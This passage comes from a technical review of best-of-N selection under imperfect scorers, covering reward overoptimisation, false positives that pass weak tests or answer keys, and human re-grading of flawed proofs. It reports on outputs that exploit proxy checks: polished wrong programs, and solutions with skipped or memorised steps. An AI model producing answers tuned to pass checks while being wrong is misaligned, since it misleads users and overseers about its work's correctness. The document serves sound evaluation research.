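| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
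| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5%, which is the relative difference between their method's best accuracy and the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. The gain is 3.3 percentage points when both are measured at their peaks and 9.6 points when both are measured at N = 512. They also describe their method's accuracy as rising throughout, although it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

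In one of the paper's examples, a problem states that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One response calculated Raymond's laundry as half of David's instead and got the wrong answer after several neat steps. The reward model ranked this response first of 1,000, but with the penalty it dropped to 996th.

That response also didn't follow the required answer format, and formatting, more than reasoning, may explain part of the decline. The 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is far below what guessing would achieve on its many multiple-choice questions. The reward model may have been selecting long responses whose answers the grader couldn't read. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so the reward model's scores made the results worse there.

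The decline also isn't a general property of GSM8K. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on 256 answers per problem from a different language model and found no statistically supported decline.

### What the average does well

None of these experiments needed a pass mark, so Aouad and colleagues could compare scorers with different scales. To compare them by false positive counts, they would first have had to choose a pass mark for each scorer.

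The average reward also reflects the size of every error, which a count ignores, and it falls when bad responses come to dominate the highest scores. This fall means that the selected responses have become worse on average by the gold standard. It is a more reliable warning than a rising false positive count, which even a good scorer can produce.

It is harder to say how much worse one response is than another, because the gold scale is based on human preferences. The gap between two scores measures how consistently people prefer one response to the other, which may have little to do with how much harm the worse one would do. For example, a dangerous mistake that few readers notice lowers a response's score very little.

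In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare responses, and call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". They prefer the win rate, which is the probability that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the original model, counting ties as half a win. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure if the scorer usually agrees with the true preference between two responses.

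The win rate depends only on how responses are ranked, so it avoids the problem of scale, but it is no better than the average reward for counting failures. One unacceptable response can beat another, so the win rate can be 90% even if every response is unacceptable.

### Why nobody can count the failures

A gold model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so its scores don't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the original model's average was zero. This makes curves easy to compare, but a score below zero then means only that a response is worse than the original model's average. Any model, however good or bad, would have many responses below its own average.

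Without a minimum standard for responses, mean reward can rise while the number of failures either rises or falls. As an invented example, suppose two scorers each select from the same language model's responses to 100 prompts. The table gives the number of selected responses at each level of gold reward.

| Gold reward | N = 1 | N = 32, scorer A | N = 32, scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
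| 0 | 80 | 75 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both scorers raise the mean by the same amount. If only responses at −2 are unacceptable, scorer A eliminates the failures and scorer B doubles them. But if the minimum acceptable reward is 2, failures fall from 90 to 75 with scorer A and to 55 with scorer B. A reader with the full distribution of gold scores would still need to know the minimum acceptable reward to tell which scorer was safer.

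Very bad responses occur in these experiments. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four of their prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Their averages don't show whether the scorers ever chose the very bad responses.

People could supply the missing standard by judging a sample of responses as acceptable or not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly notes that scorers need an extra calibration step before developers can use them for safety gating. The sample would have to cover many prompts because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Counting false positives would also require a minimum passing score for the scorer.

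The GSM8K results avoid half of this problem because an answer is either right or wrong. With the reward model alone, wrong answers rise from 207 per 1,000 problems at the best N to 285 at N = 512. With the penalty added, they rise from 174 to 189. Without a gate, a user would receive all of these wrong answers. Yu and colleagues set no pass mark, so their results don't show how many of them a gate would have stopped.

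## Experiments checked by tests and known answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, mean ground-truth reward is the share of answers that are right. Without a gate, a higher mean then always comes with fewer bad outputs. But with a gate, correct answers and false positives can rise together, and the system can get worse on particular problems even as the mean rises. Researchers have measured both effects, using extended tests for code and answer keys for mathematics.

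### A price on false positives

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of penalizing false positives. They collected 200 programs from each language model for every HumanEval task, using the ordinary tests as the scorer and the extended tests as the ground truth. The system checked the programs in random order and returned the first one that passed the ordinary tests, stopping after N attempts if none had passed.

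A correct program earned one point, a false positive lost points, and a task where no program passed scored zero. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points for a false positive and averaged the scores over 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best N was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though the scoring did not penalize computation. With a high enough penalty, the best N was zero, which means the system would score better by not attempting the tasks.

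They explain the low optimum by the mix of easy and hard tasks, and illustrate it with a simple model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. A task counts as easy if the language model solves it at least half the time. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and a single attempt at one succeeds 87% of the time. On the other 42%, a single attempt succeeds 13% of the time. The ordinary tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results per 100 tasks:

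| N | Correct programs returned | False positives | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 44.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 47.2 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 46.1 | −17.1 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 44.5 | −31.3 |
| 200 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 43.2 | −41.9 |

Going from one attempt to five adds about 14 correct programs and 14 false positives. With a penalty of 1 the best N is 2, and with a penalty of 4 it is 1.

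On a hard task, each attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a false positive. Extra attempts at hard tasks therefore lower the expected score if the penalty for a false positive is more than about 0.6 of the reward for a correct program. With a smaller penalty, no N is too large. The finding that only a few attempts are worthwhile depends on the penalty, and Stroebl and colleagues say they have no evidence about which penalty fits any real use. A hidden bug might waste a few minutes in a throwaway script, but in security software it could do far more harm than a correct program does good.

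The results also varied widely between language models. For Llama 3.1 70B, false positives became much more common as N grew. For the Code Llama and Command families, the increase was gradual, so the best N was much higher, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. Perhaps a strong model solves nearly all the easy tasks in its first few attempts, leaving only hard or badly tested ones, while a weak model is still finding correct programs for fairly easy tasks much later. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the best N for one model will suit another.

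Poor tests were common. In one analysis, on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

The value given to a withheld answer matters as much as the penalty. Iyengar counts a withheld answer as a failure in a study of an AI agent's attempts to fix 492 real software issues from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. A language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, withholding fixes rated below 0.5 rejected almost a quarter of the correct ones, which cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

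The gate did harm by that measure, but the measure does not count the wrong fixes the gate stopped. Under Stroebl and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, the gate would be worth having if it stopped more than about one in nine wrong fixes. It very probably did, since the language model rated a correct fix above a wrong one for the same issue about 75% of the time.

### Problems that get worse while the average rises

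Stroebl and colleagues' scores are averages over tasks. Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, examined each problem separately and found that results on some problems became much worse as N grew, although the average improved.

The mathematical part of the study used answers to 127 GSM8K problems from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had each written 10,000 solutions per problem. Fitas set aside 2,000 of them and scored each final answer by how often it occurred in that sample. Best-of-N drew its candidates from the other 8,000 and selected the one whose final answer had the highest score.

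In the programming part, two models, also with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, wrote 100 programs for each of 164 HumanEval+ tasks. A program's score was the share of 100 automatically generated tests it passed, and the HumanEval+ tests determined whether it was actually correct. In the table, N rises from 1 to 4,096 for GSM8K and from 1 to 100 for code. A problem counts as worse if its chance of a correct result falls by more than one percentage point.

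| | Mean at N = 1 | Mean at the largest N | Problems that got worse | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8B model | 76.8% | 88.2% | 14 of 127 | 48 points |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 93.1% | 96.9% | 3 of 127 | 36 points |
| Code, 8B model | 53.6% | 71.5% | 10 of 164 | 72 points |
| Code, 70B model | 73.7% | 78.8% | 4 of 164 | 60 points |

The GSM8K losses follow from how the scorer works. With 4,096 draws, the most popular answer is almost certain to be among the candidates, so the system returns it nearly every time, and each problem becomes either always right or always wrong. The 8B model's mean of 88.2% is exactly 112 problems out of 127, which leaves 15 always wrong. Fourteen of those are the problems that got worse, and the other had almost no correct answers to begin with.

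On the problem with the largest loss, the 8B model gave the right answer 48% of the time, but one wrong answer was slightly more common. With best-of-N, the model never solved this problem. Across all 127 problems, best-of-N still reduced the expected number of wrong answers from 29 to 15.

At N = 1, someone who asks the 48% question twice will often get two different answers, a sign that something is wrong. At N = 4,096, the system gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question no longer reveals the problem. Accepting only popular answers wouldn't help much, because about half of the model's responses supported the wrong answer. Any threshold low enough to accept a right answer with 45% support would accept this one too.

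Brown and colleagues had already seen the average level off for systems that pick an answer by voting or with a reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the harder MATH problems with 100 samples, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can be expected to level off once the most popular answer to nearly every problem is clear, because more samples then don't change which answer wins.

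Within a problem, the scorers in Fitas's study ranked a random correct response above a random wrong one between 88% and 96% of the time on average. A scorer with such an average could still work well on most problems but consistently score a wrong answer above the correct ones on a few.

The results on individual GSM8K problems are solid. Fitas divided the samples into scoring and candidate sets ten times, and between 13 and 15 problems got worse with the 8B model each time. The results on individual programming tasks are less certain because each pool contains only 100 programs. If a single program has the highest score, it has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 draws with replacement, and it is selected whenever it appears. A large loss on one task could therefore come from one or two programs that happened to be in the pool, and might not recur with a new set of 100.

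Neither part of the study used a pass mark, so its counts of worsened problems are not false positive counts. A problem the model always got wrong is never counted as worsened, but it could produce a false positive at every N.

### How often the average itself falls

Gui and colleagues looked for cases where a larger N lowers average correctness, and found few. They used PPE, a public collection of responses for testing reward models. It has 32 responses per prompt from four language models released in 2024, and about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: MATH problems, GPQA science questions, the MMLU-Pro general knowledge test, MBPP+ programming problems and the IFEval instruction-following test. They scored every task with 13 reward models, which gave 65 pairings of task and reward model.

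In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
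| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B met the definition of a downturn, which required accuracy to rise and then fall by a statistically supported amount. Selecting with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B lowered accuracy from the first extra draw. The evidence for the other two reward models was too weak after correcting for the number of pairings tested.

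These were poor scorers of code. Four of them ranked a wrong program above a correct one more than half the time, and all four did best at N = 1. The two that ranked slightly better than chance did best at N = 2. This fits the theory of Yano and colleagues, in which a scorer's ranking of ordinary pairs determines whether a second draw helps. Each reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs would have predicted the harmful pairings almost as well as Gui and colleagues' own measure, which covers only the top of the ranking. These data show little sign of scorers that rank most pairs well but fail at the top, though theory allows for them.

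A reward model's average also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy also fell by 18 points between its peak and N = 32. The other five reward models in the table also did well with some language models and badly with others. Testing a reward model on one language model's output therefore reveals little about how well it will score another's.

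The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and typically had three more lines. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to have a description of the function. They came with an explanation outside the code in 13% more cases, but were less likely to include worked examples or checks. Gui and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the high scores.

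They also tried limiting N where the scorer seemed unreliable. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average and, if so, chose a cap on N, which they tested on the other half. For the six pairings in the table, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32. Over all 65 pairings the gain was 0.9 points, because most pairings had no cap.

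This is good evidence that falling averages were uncommon for these models and tasks up to N = 32. But it doesn't contradict Fitas's results, because each curve averages about 500 prompts. On GSM8K with the 8B model, the mean rose by 11 points while 14 problems got worse, which would count as a success under Gui and colleagues' method. Fitas's largest N on GSM8K was also 128 times theirs.

### A failure caused by the input format

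Gui and colleagues also produced a downturn on purpose by giving reward models the answer without the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

For one of the four, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy now peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256. The share of pairs that it ranked correctly fell from 74% to 58%. The highest-scoring answers tended to be shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to put a final answer in the required box.

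Two further tests count against the obvious explanation, that a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question. In one, the researchers kept the normal conversation format but replaced the question with "[Question omitted]". In the other, they paired every answer with the wrong question.

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
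| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points |

Only the loss in the answer-alone test is statistically supported. In that test, the researchers put the answer where the user's message normally goes, so the reward model rated the solution as if a user had written it. This change of role could explain much of the failure. The other three reward models had no statistically supported decline even with the answer alone, and on GSM8K none of the four did.

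The experiment shows that a setup mistake can easily look like a basic limit of best-of-N. The language model, its answers and the answer key were identical in all four tests. A developer who saw only the answer-alone curve might have concluded that N should never exceed 4 on these problems, when the fault was in how the program passed text to the scorer.

### Two rates with the same name

Researchers use "false positive rate" both for the share of wrong answers that pass, the meaning used here, and for the share of passing answers that are wrong. This is why Iyengar's rate rises as the language model gets stronger, while the rate in Stroebl and colleagues' work falls.

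Iyengar used the data from Stroebl and colleagues to measure the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

The example below shows both patterns at once. It uses Iyengar's rates of 1.5% and 31%, but the accuracies are invented. Each model writes 100 programs, and every correct program passes.

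| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 10 | 87 |
| Wrong programs | 90 | 13 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

A user who receives a passing program has more reason to trust it if it came from the strong model. Yet the strong model's false positive rate is 20 times as high, and it produces about three times as many false positives per 100 programs, because so few of the weak model's programs pass. With more attempts, the weak model's false positive count would rise as more of its tasks got a passing program.

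The two rates are easy to confuse in the published descriptions. In their abstract, Stroebl and colleagues report a strong correlation between a model's accuracy and its false positive rate but don't say whether it is positive or negative. Iyengar presents the rising rate as a replication of their finding, although the two rates have different denominators.

Papers also use "false positive rate" for different quantities. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass, and reports that adding generated tests cut this from 8.27% to 2.11%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses it for the share of passing patches that are wrong, and reports 1.85% (4 of 216). Similar values of these two rates can describe very different levels of reliability. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time and 2.11% of its wrong programs pass, about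 16% of the programs that pass are wrong.

A strong model's mistakes probably pass more often because they are more likely to involve unusual inputs that the ordinary tests leave out. A weak model's program may fail on almost any input, so even a few tests will catch it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models judged written solutions. Weak models made visible errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong models were more likely to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, producing a well-structured solution with a wrong answer.

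*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect scorers, cites a scorer that judged answers without seeing the correct one. As the language model writing the answers got stronger, the scorer's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

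For reward models, part of the effect comes from the pass mark. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate mark for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. They had passed the fixed mark more often because the larger model's answers scored higher overall, whether right or wrong.

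A developer who switches to a stronger language model should therefore set a new pass mark. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests, which can also reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the added tests did not raise the false positive rate on any problem, but on 134 of 257 problems they lowered the pass rate of programs already known to be correct.

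### What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out

Scoring answers as right or wrong provides a minimum standard, which the gold-model experiments lacked. Researchers can count the failures and compare the counts across studies that use the same tests. But this scoring treats all failures as equally bad and all successes as equally good.

Stroebl and colleagues examined ten false positives by hand and found very different faults. One program was supposed to sort a list of number words but kept only one copy of any repeated word, which would silently corrupt a user's data. Another produced the correct sequence of numbers but timed out on large inputs. A third stopped with an error when given an empty list, where the extended tests required it to return an empty list. The task description may not have specified how to handle an empty list, since Stroebl and colleagues note that many of these tasks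 are ambiguous about unusual inputs. Each program counts as one false positive and would lose the same number of points under their scoring rule.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to follow rules about naming, line length and comments. False positives broke the rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule. False positives therefore tend to be worse code in other ways that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't measure. The comparison doesn't show whether a larger N improves the style of the correct programs, because the tests that select them don't check style.

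In these experiments, the mean can rise only if more answers are correct. In the film-review experiment, it could also rise because good responses got better, which could hide an increase in bad ones. Experiments with right-or-wrong scoring can't test for this, so they provide little evidence about summaries or advice, where acceptable responses range from barely adequate to excellent. The GSM8K results are also limited because the answer key checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning counts as fully correct.

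The ground truth can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that the answer key was wrong for one of their GSM8K problems, so none of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 10,000 attempts at it were marked correct. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the ordinary tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a fault in how the extended tests compared large numbers. Had they kept those tasks, every program that passed the ordinary tests would have counted as a false positive. Their rule doesn't remove tasks where the extended tests reject some correct programs but accept others, so the rejected programs can still be wrongly counted as false positives.

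## Studies in which people re-checked answers that had passed

Some solutions match the answer key despite faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying out any of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

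A blind guess among a thousand numbers would rarely be right, but a model may also have memorised the answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a model with 4 billion parameters state its final answer with no working, and looked at its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model's written solution had jumped to the right answer without justification, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. They think the model had probably memorised some answers during training, but the evidence is only a correlation.

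Whether a solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning counts as a failure depends on its use. It is enough for someone who needs only the number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. People who check the reasoning apply a stricter ground truth than the answer key, which then acts as a gate. A false positive is a solution that matches the key but fails the human check, and the share of matching solutions that are false positives is one minus the key's precision.

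People can also notice that a correct solution answers the wrong question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. The other 13 answered the question he intended. Precision was therefore 31.5% if every technically correct answer counts and 6.5% if only answers to the intended question count. The study applied one pass/fail check to hard problems, so it doesn't show the effect of changing N.

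### A gap that persists as N grows

Wang and colleagues compared automatic accuracy, the share of problems where the selected answer matches the answer key, with manual accuracy, which also requires sound reasoning. They used three general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The test set had 90 problems from AIME, 100 from MATH-500 and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. In the best-of-N tests, a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 256 solutions. Human annotators checked the selected solutions step by step for logical errors, miscalculations, misunderstood concepts and skipped steps.

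Both accuracies generally rose with N, but a gap between them remained at every N. The same happened when a reward model guided the search one step at a time. The paper shows the gaps only in a graph and describes them as persistent, without giving their size or saying that they widen.

Manual accuracy here is the mean ground-truth reward, and the gap between automatic and manual accuracy is the false positive count divided by the number of problems. If the gap stayed constant while automatic accuracy rose, matching answers would be becoming more trustworthy. For example, if automatic accuracy rose from 20% to 40% and the gap stayed at 8 points, the share of matching answers that were false positives would fall from 40% to 20%. Small changes in the gap would be hard to see, because one AIME problem is worth 1.1 points.

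On AIME at N = 256, the general-purpose models had a much higher false positive share than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. The largest Qwen model had a higher share on harder benchmarks.

The annotators' standard left room for judgement. They could overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, yet one of the published false positives contains an error of roughly that kind. The solution required the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, and the model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, which doesn't change the whole-number part. Other annotators might have accepted that solution, and the paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed.

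### A share that climbs with the attempts needed

Rao and colleagues also had people test the prediction that rare passes are less reliable, as part of their work on iterative alignment, in which a model is repeatedly trained on its own passing and failing answers.

Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program compared them with the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three people with mathematics PhDs then judged 100 passing answers from each group. Each answer went to one person, who didn't know its group. Two language models judged 1,000 passing answers from each group. The table gives the share they considered false.

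| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics PhDs | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With samples of 100, the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to chance, though the rise from 28% to 35% could be. The first group leaves out problems where the first two answers both passed. Those are probably the easiest problems, so the share among all passing answers may well be below 28%.

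The Bayesian argument for this pattern starts from not knowing how good the model is at a given problem. As in the accept/reject model, p is the chance of a sound solution, f the chance that an unsound one passes, and s the chance that any attempt passes. The argument assumes that every sound solution passes and that all values of p are equally likely at first. Seeing one pass in N attempts then makes each value of p plausible in proportion to

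s(1 − s)^(N−1).

Each additional failure shifts belief towards lower values of p, and the lower p is, the likelier it is that a pass is false. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected false positive share therefore always rises with N. Working out their integral gives a simple formula for it:

Nf / (1 + Nf).

With f = 0.1, the share is 17% at N = 2, 29% at N = 4 and 44% at N = 8. The N = 8 figure is well below their simpler estimate because it allows for the possibility that the model can solve the problem but failed by chance.

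The formula fits the human verdicts fairly well. Setting f to 0.19 matches the first group and predicts 36% to 43% when the first pass comes on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% to 60% when it comes on the fifth to eighth. The observed figures were 35%, just below the first range, and 49%, at the bottom of the second. The fit is only approximate because the groups include problems with more than one pass and f surely varies between problems.

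An older check also found that false positives were more common when passes were rare, but at a much lower rate than in the newer data. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Minerva models, reports a false positive share of 8% for single answers to MATH questions. The share was about 30% for questions where the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 answers matched the key. For the formula to give 30% at N = 256, f would have to be about 0.0017, roughly a hundredth of the value that fits the newer data. The likelihood that a late pass is a false positive therefore depends not only on the number of attempts, but also on how easily the model can reach the right answer without solving the problem and how strict the human checkers are.

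Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong answer key by replacing the correct answer with "0" on 20% of the training problems. Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer matching the false key on 4.3% of those problems with N = 2 and on 28.1% with N = 16. If each attempt independently had a 2.2% chance of matching, the rates would be 4.3% and 30%, so the extra attempts alone can explain nearly all of the increase.

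The effect on training with correct keys was less clear. Going from N = 2 to N = 16 lowered Llama's average benchmark score from 21.7 to 20.7 but raised Qwen3-4B's from 56.7 to 57.8. With the same number of training pairs at both values of N, Llama scored 21.3 and 21.4.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The persistent gap covers all problems at a given N, while the climbing share covers only problems that first pass late. Late passes can be much less reliable without changing the overall figures much, because there are few of them. Suppose that 50 of 100 problems have a passing answer after two attempts, 60 after four and 66 after eight. If the system keeps the first passing answer and the PhDs' shares apply to each new group, the results are:

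| Attempts | Passing answers | Sound | False positives | False share, newly passed | False share, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 36.0 | 14.0 | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 60 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 35% | 29% |
| 8 | 66 | 45.6 | 20.4 | 49% | 31% |

The share of false positives among newly passed problems nearly doubles, but the overall share rises by only three points. The numbers of sound answers and false positives both increase. A graph of 90 problems would show a persistent gap between automatic and manual accuracy, but it would be easy to miss that the gap is growing.

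The selection methods also differ. In best-of-N, a sound solution can shrink the gap by outscoring an earlier false positive, but only if the model writes one. Mang and colleagues measured the share of AIME problems for which at least one of N attempts matched the answer key, and the share for which at least one attempt was sound. The gap between these shares widened with N. They also collected 32 questions on which their model had matched the key at least once in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning, so no scorer could have selected a sound solution to any of them.

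### People grading the winners of best-of-8

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check against a key, so someone has to read it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics, who graded more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and chose the one it judged best. The judges normally saw o4-mini's notes on possible errors, but in this experiment they didn't, so that the model couldn't influence how they graded its choices.

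Without selection, 26% of proofs were correct. When o4-mini marked each proof as right or wrong, or scored it from 0 to 7, the share rose to 36%. When it compared proofs in pairs in a tournament, the share rose to 47%. On a larger set of 134 problems, the tournament raised the share by 17 points. The first two methods stopped improving after about five proofs, while the tournament kept improving up to eight.

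Selecting proofs by tournament gave the best average score, but the tournaments had no pass mark, and more than half of the winners were still wrong. Marking each proof as right or wrong selects less well, but it allows every proof to be rejected if none is good enough.

### How well language models replace human judges

In the study by Rao and colleagues, the DeepSeek judge found roughly half as many false positives as the PhDs, and the Qwen judge about a quarter as many, even though both judges were instructed to fail any solution they weren't convinced was fully reliable. Both judges' figures still about doubled between the first group and the last. Those figures could have shown that late passes are less reliable, but not how many were false.

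Human error is unlikely to explain the difference. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about a tenth of their proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Correcting the PhDs' figures for that error rate would change 28% to 26% and leave 49% unchanged. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader overlooked an error, so human counts of false positives may well be too low.

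Newer judges matched human graders more closely. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at spotting false positives, but Mang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro against experts. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are really false positives with the share of false positives that the judge flags. In the test by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of 292 proofs, close to the rate at which two people agreed.

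High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate count. In the two-attempt group, the DeepSeek judge could have agreed with the PhDs on as many as 84% of answers while missing more than half of the false positives. Nearly all its errors would have been in the same direction, so they would not have cancelled out.

A judge can also rank language models well and still misjudge individual answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on proofs by 14 models. The grader's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper recommends human checks of individual grades. A false positive count depends on those individual grades, especially the grades of bad answers. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader with no reference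 solution or marking scheme overrated the weakest proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale.

Expert referees in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. This may add to false positives, because a judge that gives credit for detail would tend to pass such a proof.

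Developers can't correct a language model's count with a fixed multiplier. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared language-model judges with experts on university-level proofs and found that the judges' leniency varied considerably between fields of mathematics. A multiplier measured on algebra proofs might therefore be badly wrong for another field. Whether the judge and the proof's writer belonged to the same model family made almost no difference to leniency.

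## Measures that show both the average and the failures

Even when everyone accepts the ground truth, an evaluator has to decide how to summarise it. Several measures account for both good responses and failures, though each leaves something out.

### Net value

The most direct approach, already used in the accept/reject theory, is to put a price on failure. For a system with a gate,

net value = T − cF,

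where T is the number of acceptable responses that pass and F is the number of false positives. The price c is the harm from one false positive divided by the benefit from one acceptable response. A withheld response counts as zero.

Comparing two settings doesn't require an exact value of c. If setting 2 passes more acceptable responses than setting 1 but also more false positives, their net values are equal when

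c = (T₂ − T₁)/(F₂ − F₁).

Setting 2 is better if c is below this break-even value, and setting 1 is better if it is above. The break-even value for the film-review guardrail was 3.3, so a developer would only need to judge whether a false positive does more harm than that.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* writes the same score with a threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of (1 − τ)p − τ(1 − p), which simplifies to p − τ, so the system should answer only if p is greater than τ. Dividing the score by 1 − τ gives net value with c = τ/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out 5.7 correct ones.

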